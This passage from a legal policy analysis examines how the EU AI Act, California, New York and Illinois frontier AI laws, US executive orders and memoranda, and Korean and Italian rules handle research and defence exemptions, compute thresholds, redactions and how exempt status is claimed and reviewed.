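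He prefers an argument based on Recital 97, under which a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Frontier companies usually have to do this to make a model useful internally, because it needs software, tools and permissions before it can write and run code. The same reasoning could apply to a defence ministry's own model once the ministry builds a system around it, unless the military clause exempts the model as well as the system.

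Pistillo also argues that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would cover a company's internal systems based on narrow models but miss those based on its most capable ones. That would be an odd result for a law that treats the most capable models as the most likely source of systemic risk.

Recital 97 also contains a good argument against Pistillo. It says that the duties on models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The provider could also argue that, because recitals cannot override articles, Recital 97 cannot turn internal use into a sale or supply on the market. Pistillo would reply that the recital only explains what the article means, which EU case law allows. The case for covering internal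 systems is therefore stronger than the case for covering internal models, but the duties linked to compute apply to models.

### A company that uses its model for AI research

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The run would take about 58 days on the cluster of 25,000 H100s from earlier examples. The company never sells the model, but its engineers, some of them in the EU, use it inside an agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. The agent writes training code and runs experiments for the company's next commercial model.

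During training, the company can rely on the definition in Article 3(63) and on Article 2(8), if that exemption covers the whole run. It would still have to consider the two-week notification rule if it planned to sell the model. If it always meant to keep the model internal, it can reasonably argue that it has nothing to notify yet.

On Pistillo's reading, the position changes when the engineers start using the agent, because the company has then put a system into service for its own use. Article 2(6) would not apply, because research to improve a commercial model is product-oriented. Under Recital 97 the model would also count as placed on the market, and since its training compute is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the company would have to notify the Commission and assess the model's systemic risks. Pistillo adds that the Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic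 risk, so signatories would have to test the model for it.

The company would probably answer that the agent is an internal process and that its engineers could build the next product without it. This is plausible if the agent only saves them some time, but less so if it does much of the development. The question is already practical. Pistillo quotes a frontier company's plan to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, and OpenAI said that month, in its post *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had reached this goal.

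Small changes in how the company uses the model would alter the result:

| How the company uses the model | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Researchers study the bare model, with no system built around it | Outside the Act until the company releases the model or builds it into a system that it puts into service |
| An agent built on the model helps to develop the next product, with staff in the EU | Covered on Pistillo's reading, though the company can dispute the duties on the model |
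| The same agent works entirely outside the EU, and nobody uses its output there | Outside the Act |
| The company trained the model solely to answer a scientific question and uses it for nothing else | Outside the Act under Article 2(6) |
| The company trained the model to sell it, then decided to keep it for science | Unclear, because the original purpose was commercial |

The company makes this assessment itself, and the same model moves to another row once the staff studying it connect it to the coding agent. California's SB 53 avoids much of this uncertainty by expressly requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models.

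### The Commission's promised guidance

The European Commission has promised guidance on Articles 2(6) and 2(8), but does not appear to have published any by early October 2026. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* listed eleven sets of guidelines that the Commission would develop during 2026. The research exemptions were not on the list, but the Commission mentioned them separately, saying that stakeholders had asked for clearer guidance and that it would "make this a priority".

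Some of the listed guidelines have appeared. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (Data Protection Report, 2026) describes draft guidelines on high-risk systems that the Commission published on 19 May, and *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (SCL, 2026) reported another set in July. In the opening recitals of the July amendments to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), legislators acknowledged that consultations had revealed a need for clarification, but they did not define scientific research or rewrite the exemptions.

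The forthcoming guidance may not resolve the questions about large models. According to the European Commission, requests for guidance came especially from people working on medicines and medical devices, who asked how the exemptions apply to pre-clinical research and product development. Guidance written for them could explain when a hospital study becomes real-world testing without settling whether an AI company's internal research agent brings the company's model within the Act.

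### Exemptions for colleges and for research not offered to the public

A law can instead base a research exemption on the institution that does the work. New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, excluded accredited colleges and universities from its definition of "large developers" to the extent that they were engaged in academic research. New York has since amended the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, so any exemption will depend on the amended text.

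An outsider can look up whether a college is accredited, but the words "to the extent" make the exemption depend on the purpose of the work as well. Accreditation doesn't show whether a university that trains a frontier model for a corporate partner is doing academic research, commercial development or both.

Under the 2025 text, if someone transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the recipient became the large developer and took on the duties from then on. A company therefore could not buy a university's model outright and keep the benefit of the academic exemption. A licence is a harder case because the transfer rule would not apply if the university kept some of its rights, and the company using the model might never have trained a frontier model itself. The state would then have to argue that the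 university's work had gone beyond academic research.

China's interim measures on generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, do not apply to companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering a service to the public in mainland China. The exemption does not depend on the type of institution or its purpose, so a commercial laboratory is treated the same as a university. A Chinese company that used a very large model only for its own product research would be outside the measures, whereas a European company doing the same would face the uncertainty described above.

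The Chinese exclusion is easier to apply because a regulator can usually see whether a service is open to the public. It also exempts every model that a company keeps internal. But the measures have no compute threshold, so the exclusion does not exempt large training runs from any duty triggered by their size.

### Apertus and the EU threshold

Public research is already close to the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Apertus is an open language model that two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released in September 2025. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. They reported roughly 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. The formula given earlier produces a similar figure:

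6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The reported figure is about two thirds of 10²⁵. It is 67 times the indicative figure of 10²³ at which a model may count as general-purpose, and about a fifteenth of the 10²⁶ used in American state laws. The run would take just under eight days on the cluster of 25,000 H100s in the earlier examples.

The research exemptions probably do not protect Apertus in the EU, even though universities made it, because its developers released it to the public. Being based in Switzerland does not exempt them, since the Act also applies to providers outside the EU that place models on its market. Apertus avoids the presumption of systemic risk because its training compute was below 10²⁵ FLOP. A successor trained with 50% more compute would pass that threshold, and its developers would have to notify the Commission if they released it in the EU. If they kept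 it in the laboratory and used it only for scientific research, Article 2(6) would probably exempt it, and they would not have to notify anyone.

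## Government bodies and contractors under American frontier AI laws

The EU AI Act explicitly excludes defence work. American rules on frontier AI mostly have no such exclusion, but they place duties on a "company" or a "person". A government agency is usually neither, so its compute falls outside the rules anyway. This does not exempt a contractor that trains a model for the Pentagon, because the contractor is a company.

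### The 2023 order and its two reports

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), in October 2023. It had the widest reporting duties on AI compute of the American rules discussed here. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules the following year (Federal Register, 2024).

Companies developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model" had to report their training plans, security measures and the results of tests for dangerous behaviour. The term meant a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as designing weapons. A separate duty required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power.

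Only companies had to file the model report, but "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" had to file the cluster report. A public laboratory might therefore have had to report its cluster but not the model it trained there.

The proposed rule kept the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second, with machines joined by links faster than 300 gigabits per second. About 100,000 H100s would reach that speed in 16-bit format. The proposal did not specify a number format, and an H100 is about twice as fast in an 8-bit format, so a cluster of 50,000 might also have counted.

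The proposal replaced the order's two groups with a single "covered U.S. person". The term included American citizens and residents, anyone located in the country, and any entity organised under the laws of the United States or a jurisdiction within it. The Commerce Department also defined "company" to include non-profit bodies, such as academic institutions and research centres. The proposal had no research exemption, so a university that passed either threshold would have had to report.

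It had no express exemption for government either. Read literally, "any entity" organised under American law could include a federal agency. But American courts usually presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the government, and the Supreme Court applied that presumption to the Postal Service in *Return Mail* (2019). The Commerce Department expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and described them all as well-resourced technology companies, so it evidently did not expect the Defense Department to file.

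The Commerce Department's rule would have required defence contractors to report on their AI models. The department based the rule on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President collect information about whether American industry can support national defence. It wanted to know which models would be available for military equipment, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, so exempting defence work would have defeated the purpose. The Defense Production Act protects the information companies submit by prohibiting its publication unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. Under the EU's exclusion for defence work, companies have no such information to submit.

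Under the proposal, a covered person would have had to email the Commerce Department every quarter about training runs and computing clusters planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. Anyone who had filed once and had nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters. The proposal had no separate procedure for classified work, although the department recognised that the information was extremely sensitive and invited comments on how to collect and store it.

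The department ran a first compulsory survey in January 2024, but the rule was still a proposal when President Trump rescinded the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates the rescission to 20 January 2025. The state laws that followed set a threshold for models but not for clusters, so they do not require public or private owners to report a cluster because of its size.

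### Who counts as a developer under the state acts

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as modelled in significant part on the other two. The New York and Illinois acts both take effect on 1 January 2027.

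All three acts use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define "frontier developers", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a developer qualifies as soon as it starts training a model above that threshold. In the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the total includes compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning and other material modifications.

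A frontier developer must be a "person". New York and Illinois define a person as an individual, company, corporation, association or similar body, or "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". SB 53, the model for both laws, uses the same approach. A state agency or the US Army is neither listed nor a nongovernmental organisation, so it can train a model of any size without becoming a frontier developer.

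The status of public universities is less clear, because some of them are legally corporations. The University of California, for example, is a corporation called the Regents. But the word "other" implies that the corporations on the list are nongovernmental too. The definition therefore probably excludes public universities, though it covers private ones.

New York's amended act expressly keeps an exception for academic research at accredited colleges in the state and adds one for Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to the state's researchers. Unlike the college exception, the Empire AI exception applies regardless of the work's purpose, so it covers everything the consortium itself does. It does not cover a company that trains its own model on the consortium's machines, because that company is a separate legal person.

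The same distinction applies to California's planned public cloud, CalCompute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as establishing the cluster at the University of California for start-ups and researchers. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) describes only a consortium to design a framework for it, as a first step. If a start-up trained a model there with more than 10²⁶ operations, the start-up would be the frontier developer. Neither the university nor the state would have to file a report for supplying the machines, whereas the 2024 proposal might have required whoever possessed a large enough cluster to report it.

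Private organisations run many federal laboratories, so coverage may depend on who trains the model. The Department of Energy owns Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, but UChicago Argonne, a limited liability company, operates it. The Illinois act includes limited liability companies in its list of persons, so it would appear to cover UChicago Argonne if the company trained a frontier model at the laboratory. The act would not cover the same training run if the department's own employees carried it out.

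A state could not cover federal agencies just by rewriting its definition, because the constitutional doctrine of intergovernmental immunity bars states from directly regulating the federal government's operations. States can generally apply their laws to federal contractors, provided the laws do not single them out or conflict with federal law. The states therefore gave up little power by leaving federal agencies out of their definitions, but the definitions also leave out state agencies, which the legislatures were free to include.

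### The revenue test and research institutions

The acts require every frontier developer to publish basic information when it deploys a model, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. "Large frontier developers" must also publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

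| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Threshold for heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Government bodies | Outside the definition of a person | Same | Same |
| Colleges | No express exemption | Exempt for academic research | No express exemption |
| Conflict with a federal contract | The act gives way | No clause | No clause |
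| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that SB 53 lacks New York's exemption for academic institutions. Outside New York, a private research institution has to rely on the revenue test, which protects a small non-profit laboratory but not a rich university. Harvard, for instance, has operating revenue of more than $6 billion a year. New York and Illinois do not define "gross revenues", so a university could dispute whether grants, hospital income or tuition count, but the largest universities would probably exceed $500 million under any likely definition.

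Whether a developer owes these duties has little to do with whether its work is research. A private university with a teaching hospital could owe the full set of duties for a scientific model, while a public university owed none. A young company preparing a commercial release could also fall below the revenue threshold. A defence contractor could not easily avoid the duties by training the model in a small subsidiary, because affiliates' revenue counts towards the threshold.

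The revenue test also affects enforcement. In New York and Illinois, the main civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation apply only to large frontier developers. A small research institute that trained a frontier model would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours, but it would not face those penalties if it failed to.

### Lawful federal activity

New York and Illinois also leave risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" out of the catastrophic risks that developers have to assess. Both states define a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including autonomous cyberattacks. A company that supplies an offensive cyber system to the military therefore does not have to treat the military's lawful use of it as a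 catastrophic risk.

The act still covers the model despite the exclusion. Its developer still has to consider whether thieves could use the model to build a biological weapon, or whether the model could evade the developer's control. The developer must also report some incidents even without a finding of catastrophic risk, including a loss of control that causes death or injury. If this happened during a federal operation, the developer would need a reason beyond the exclusion, such as federal secrecy law, not to report it.

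### Redactions

New York and Illinois allow a developer to redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. California's rule is similar. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, but only as far as the reason for secrecy permits. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

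A redaction leaves more evidence than an exclusion, because readers can see that the developer published a report, that part of it is missing and usually why. If the reason is also secret, they may learn only that something is missing. But the developer decides what to redact without asking an official to confirm that national security requires it, and neither New York nor Illinois requires it to file the unredacted text with the state.

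The acts also do not require developers to disclose how much compute they used. A transparency report must include the model's release date, languages, kinds of output and intended uses, but need not include its training compute. The disclosure statements that large developers must file in New York and Illinois identify the company, its owners and its contacts. A full, unredacted set of these documents could show that training a model took more than 10²⁶ operations without showing whether it took twice that number or 20 times.

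From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to the unredacted versions of what they publish, so the auditor can check what they removed. To protect national security or trade secrets, the company can require the auditor to read the documents on its premises and forbid copies or notes. The auditor's report must describe any material failures to comply, and the company must publish a redacted version and send it to the state. The company must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

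These security rules would work well for trade secrets, but classified information is harder to handle because an auditor needs federal permission to see it, which a state act cannot give. The audit clause has no exception for classified material, so a contractor would have to find an auditor with the necessary clearance or argue that federal law overrides the access requirement. In the second case, the audit would leave out the company's classified work, which is the part outsiders know least about.

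Employees may also act as a check. Illinois prohibits frontier developers from using contracts to stop staff who handle safety incidents from reporting serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities. The act does not declassify anything, so an employee on a secret project would usually be safer reporting to a federal official with clearance.

### Conflicts with federal contracts

SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal government body and a frontier developer. New York and Illinois did not copy this clause. Contractors there must rely on redaction, or on the general rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law.

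The effect depends mainly on what counts as a strict conflict. A contract that prohibits a company from publishing a model's capabilities probably does not release the company from reporting, because it can redact them from its published report. A contract that prohibits the company from acknowledging the model at all creates a strict conflict, since any report would reveal the model's existence. The words "to the extent" limit the release to the conflicting duties, so the company still has to comply for its other models.

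The argument for the clause is that a contractor should not have to choose between breaching a federal contract and breaking state law. The objection is that the agency and the contractor write the contract, so they could create a conflict by adding a broad confidentiality term, and a state official might not be allowed to read the contract to check. The strict conflict requirement limits this only if someone outside the contract can test whether the conflict exists. The clause does not require the contractor to tell the state that it is relying on the clause.

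### One base model, two versions

Suppose a company with revenue of several billion dollars operates in all three states and trains a base model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The training run would take about 174 days on the cluster of 25,000 H100s in the earlier examples. The company adapts one copy of the model for the Defense Department under a classified contract and another for civilian customers.

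The company becomes a frontier developer when it starts the base run, whoever the customer is. It must have a safety framework, and from 2027 it must file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois. It does not have to mention the run or the contract in any of these documents.

| Event | Duty under the state acts | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of the classified version | Publish a transparency report, because supplying a third party counts as deployment | Passages that would harm national security; in California, perhaps the whole report |
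| Company staff use the classified version | Send the state summaries of any assessment of internal-use risks, normally every three months | The redaction rule covers only published documents, so the company must rely on federal law or, in California, the contract clause |
| Release of the civilian version | Publish a full transparency report | Trade secrets and other protected details, but not information merely because the military also uses the base model |

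The first row has an exception, because supplying a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. The company could therefore send early versions to the Defense Department for testing without publishing a report. The duty to publish would begin once the department received the model for ordinary use.

The civilian release would show that the company had trained a frontier model but would not reveal the classified version. Because both versions share a base training run, the public could know about most of the compute without knowing one of its purposes. If the company had trained the base model only for the Defense Department, the public might learn of that compute only through a heavily redacted report or, in California, not at all.

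The result changes if the base run is smaller. Suppose it takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations, adapting the civilian version adds 5 × 10²⁴, and adapting the classified version adds 3 × 10²⁵:

civilian version: 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations

classified version: 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

Only the classified version is now a frontier model. If the company has no other frontier models, publishing a safety framework would itself suggest that it had a secret model above the threshold. Redacting passages would not hide the model's existence, so the case for a strict conflict with the contract is stronger here.

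The acts do not cover the classified version if the Defense Department does the last stage of training itself. The company supplies the base model, which is below the threshold, and the department's own staff add 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The finished model takes the same amount of compute as before, but no "person" has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, so there is no frontier developer. If a contractor's engineers did the same work on the department's machines, the contractor could be a frontier developer.

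### The voluntary federal framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in 2026, creates a category of "covered frontier models" and treats them as potential dual-use tools, but the Congressional Research Service describes the oversight as voluntary, without licensing or advance approval. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) reports that federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to design a framework for developers to engage with the government before releasing a model.

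A voluntary framework needs no exemption for defence or research, because developers can decline to take part. It also focuses on model releases, and a contractor that trains a model solely for one agency may never release it in the ordinary sense. That agency will already know about the model as the customer, but whether other agencies learn of it depends on what the customer shares.

Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* describes the new order as broader in reach than the 2023 one, though technically voluntary. That may be true of the government's involvement with companies, but the 2023 order was a better source of information about compute because it made reporting mandatory and covered clusters as well as models. Under a voluntary framework, an official who hears nothing from a company cannot tell whether it has no large model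 or has chosen not to discuss one.

States cannot require federal agencies to report their own training runs, so any such duty would have to come from the federal government. If Congress borrowed the states' definition of a person, those agencies would still be exempt. The 2024 proposal's broader wording, which covers any entity organised under American law, would be a better starting point, but a statute would need to name government agencies expressly because courts presume that "person" excludes the government.

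## How exempt status is claimed, recorded and reviewed

Procedures for claiming an exemption differ in who decides, what they file, who can object, and when anyone reviews the decision. For the EU's defence and research exclusions, the developer decides alone and files nothing. An American civilian agency that excuses one of its AI systems from a risk-management practice must write down its reasons and report the decision within 30 days. Neither procedure requires a record of how much compute the system or model used.

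### Notified and excluded models in the EU

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires providers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model meets the 10²⁵ FLOP condition. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, so the Commission has a file on every such model.

The provider can argue in the same notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument. If it does, the stricter duties do not apply to the model, but the Commission still has the notification, the provider's arguments and its own decision.

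The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider if it has new, detailed and objective reasons, and can ask again six months after a refusal. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets.

The Act does not require a developer that relies on the military exclusion or a research exclusion to record its reasons, even privately. It does require this of a provider that thinks its system poses no significant risk despite being used in a field the Act treats as high-risk, such as recruitment. That provider must document its assessment before selling the system and show it to the authorities on request. The authorities can fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

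If developers kept a similar note for exclusions, they would not have to disclose anything secret unless an authority asked to see it. The note would at least record what the developer believed about the model's purpose at the time, which would help if the developer later sold the model to civilian customers.

### What the AI Office could do about a wrong claim

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, would first have to learn that the model exists. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to a model that appears to meet the conditions for systemic risk. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider, but a model made for one ministry has no such customers. Employees can use a whistleblowing channel that the AI Office opened in November 2025. However, the EU's whistleblower directive leaves national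 laws on classified information in place, so an employee on a secret project could still face prosecution.

Once the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that it was not notified about, it can designate the model under Article 52. The Commission can also request documents, test the model, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect or misleading answers.

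The Commission has these powers only over providers of general-purpose models that the Act covers. A firm with a valid exclusion could therefore refuse a request for documents, but the Commission might need those documents to find out whether the exclusion was valid. The Commission could respond with a formal decision, which the firm could challenge in the EU courts, and the judges would then have to decide whether the exclusion applied.

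Suppose a newspaper reports that a firm has used 25,000 H100s for five weeks on a project for an unnamed customer. That is enough compute to train the model in the earlier defence example, which was above the EU threshold. The AI Office asks about the project, and the firm replies that it built a system exclusively for a defence ministry. To check this, the AI Office would have to see the contract or ask the ministry.

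The ministry could refuse as well. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The Court of Justice interprets this article strictly and expects the state to show that it needs the exception. Article 348 allows the Commission to take a state directly to the Court for misusing Article 346, and the Court gives its ruling in private. The Court can therefore examine a secret claim without making it public, but the Commission would probably sue a government over its defence only in a serious case.

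The AI Office's position is much stronger if the firm later sells the model to civilian customers, because the Office can then demand the firm's training records. In practice, an EU exclusion is most likely to be reviewed after the exempt use has ended.

### Italy's constitutional limits

Italy's AI law, Law 132/2025, took effect in October 2025. It excludes national security and defence work, including some police operations, but this work must still respect the fundamental rights and freedoms in the Italian constitution. A separate regulation under Italy's 2007 intelligence law is meant to set out how the intelligence services apply these principles.

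The security bodies still decide for themselves whether the exclusion applies, and the law does not require them to file a public notice. But someone harmed by an excluded system can cite a constitutional standard in the AI law itself. The Act's military clause has no such standard, although national constitutions and human rights treaties also apply.

A constitutional limit helps only if someone can bring a case. If the police use an AI system and wrongly identify someone, that person might find out and sue, but training a large model on a ministry's own chips may not affect anyone who could sue. The Italian law also adds no duties on general-purpose models beyond those in the EU Act, so its exclusion does not exempt any training run from a separate Italian threshold.

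### South Korea's list of defence and security tasks

South Korea's AI Basic Act excludes AI developed and used only for defence or national security, and leaves the details to a presidential decree. According to the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Article 2 of the draft specifies which tasks count as defence and national security. The ministry's summary does not mention an application, a register, or an official who must designate each system.

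The final wording may differ from the draft. The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026 without some of the provisions announced during drafting, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2026).

A list of exempt tasks could establish in advance whether, for example, border surveillance counts as national security, which EU developers have to work out from case law. It cannot establish whether a particular model is used only for border surveillance. If developers and agencies decide that themselves, the Korean procedure is close to the EU's. If a minister had to designate each system by name, at least one ministry would have a list of the exempt systems.

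The draft has a more formal procedure for deciding whether AI is "high-impact", a Korean category for systems that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. A company can ask the science ministry to confirm whether its system qualifies. The ministry normally has 30 days to answer and can extend this once by 30 days if it gives written reasons. Operators of high-impact systems must keep their risk-management records for five years. The summary describes nothing comparable for defence AI.

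Someone who suspects a false claim can report it to the ministry, which can investigate possible violations. Under the draft, the ministry can decline to investigate if it already has enough evidence or if the person made the report for an improper purpose. Reporting would help with a commercial system that its owner wrongly described as military, because customers or competitors could notice it. They would have little chance of noticing a model that stayed inside a secure data centre.

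### Inventories and waivers in American civilian agencies

American civilian agencies have the most detailed procedure, set out in M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the policy has a single "high-impact AI" category for uses that may affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must follow minimum risk-management practices for these uses, such as testing the system before deployment.

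Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* reports that agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. They must also publish any waivers from the minimum practices, with the reasons for them.

Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a specific AI application after determining in writing that following the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must base this determination on an assessment of the system's risks in its context. The officer can revoke the waiver at any time and must tell OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking it.

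An agency that withholds an AI use from the public inventory must still publish the total number of uses that have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each. The public can therefore learn that an agency has, say, three secret uses with waivers, but not what they are. Few other exemptions produce a public count of this kind.

The guidance also requires agencies to have a legal reason, such as an exemption under freedom of information law, for keeping a use out of the public inventory. They must still publish whatever details they can, and they cannot withhold a use just to avoid embarrassment or hide inefficiency. OMB receives the full entry either way, including a field that shows whether the agency wants to withhold it from the public.

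However, the procedure has three gaps:

- The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to file inventories.
- Civilian agencies can leave out AI that they use as part of a national security system.
- They can also leave out AI used for basic or applied research, unless they are developing it for their own use, it significantly influences decisions about individuals, or they have an approved plan to bring it into their operations.

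The Defense Department's exemption is narrower for waivers. The department must report waivers for AI outside its national security systems, because OMB excuses only the intelligence agencies from doing so. But OMB has no Defense Department inventory to compare these reports with, so a missing one is harder to notice.

Thomson Reuters' *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025) notes that the Trump administration's memorandums exclude national security systems, as President Biden's did. A system that an agency has already listed in its inventory can also become part of a national security system later. The guidance allows agencies to remove uses that no longer meet the criteria for inclusion. An agency that stops using a system must list it as retired for one more year, but the guidance does not require a similar notice when a system becomes part of a national security system. A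 reader comparing two years' inventories would see that the entry was missing but not why.

The inventory has no field for compute. Agencies report the purpose of each use, its stage of development, whether a vendor supplied it, and the data used to train or test the model, but not the number of chips, parameters or operations. An agency that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and used it to sort correspondence would fill in the same form as one that bought a small commercial product for the task.

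The inventory also records uses rather than models. If a national laboratory trained that large model purely for applied research, the laboratory could leave it out. The model might then appear ten times if ten offices later used it for different tasks. If the inventory added a compute field, it would therefore count the same training run more than once unless each entry also identified the model.

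Agencies have not always filled in the existing fields correctly. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined. The instructions have since changed, but the finding shows that required reports need to be checked.

### The 2024 framework for national security systems

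A national security system is, broadly, an information system that a government agency, or a contractor on its behalf, runs for intelligence, military command, weapons or similar missions. Agencies generally decide which of their own systems qualify, using criteria in federal law and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

In October 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and a framework for using AI in these systems. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the framework prohibited some uses, identified high-impact uses that needed more scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. One prohibited use was removing human control from decisions about nuclear weapons.

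The procedure resembled the civilian one. An agency's chief AI officer could issue a written waiver of a minimum practice. Each agency had to list its high-impact uses every year and report them to the president's national security adviser. Most of this information stayed inside the government, but an official outside the agency could compare one year's list with the next.

The framework classified AI by how agencies used it. Size alone did not require an agency to list a training run, so an agency could train a model above 10²⁶ operations without an entry if it did not put the model to a high-impact use. The list would therefore have been good evidence of sensitive uses but poor evidence of how much compute agencies used.

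### The 2026 replacement

On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced NSM-25 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which rescinds the earlier memorandum and its associated guidance. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes the change as a move from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first".

NSPM-11 requires OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), the federal committee that sets security rules for these systems, to write a governance policy. The memorandum itself contains no new list of prohibited or high-impact uses. The policy must include reporting requirements and should be as consistent as appropriate with the civilian rules, including M-25-21. It was due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026.

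Neither body appears to have published the policy by early October. They may still have met the deadline, because they could have issued a policy on classified systems without publishing it. A classified annex to NSPM-11 was due on the same day. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether national security agencies still have to list their high-impact uses or who can now grant a waiver. Individual agencies may have kept their own rules in the meantime, since NSPM-11 requires them to update those rules after the new guidance appears.

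The only waiver procedure in NSPM-11 deals with a different problem, contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies must end these contracts to the extent that the law allows. One of the policies is that no company should be able to disable or materially modify an AI system the government depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency head can set up a process for making exceptions where national security requires a company's services. Each exception can last no more than a year, and the agency head must personally report it in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

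This is a clear procedure, with a named decision-maker, a written record and an expiry date. But the record shows which companies the government continues to work with, not which AI systems the government has excused from safety practices. NSPM-11 also does not require agencies to publish the exceptions. It creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company or campaign group could not sue an agency for breaking the memorandum itself.

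### Disagreement over NSPM-11

EPIC's main criticism is that NSPM-11 tells agencies to respect constitutional rights and privacy but gives them little information about how. In EPIC's view, the new memorandum lacks the concrete steps that were in the 2024 framework. EPIC also objects to references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because the Constitution protects many noncitizens too.

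Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, were less critical in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, a former Defense Department official, sees more continuity than change in the policies that affect national security agencies. He supports making commanders responsible for how their forces use AI, which was also part of Biden's approach. His main doubt is whether the administration will accept outside checks on its power.

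Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, points out that NSM-25 relied on NIST to test frontier models, and companies took part voluntarily. NSPM-11 moves testing into the national security agencies and makes it part of their contracts. He thinks this can work if the agencies develop good testing methods and independent evaluation, but he wants Congress to put the main safeguards into law.

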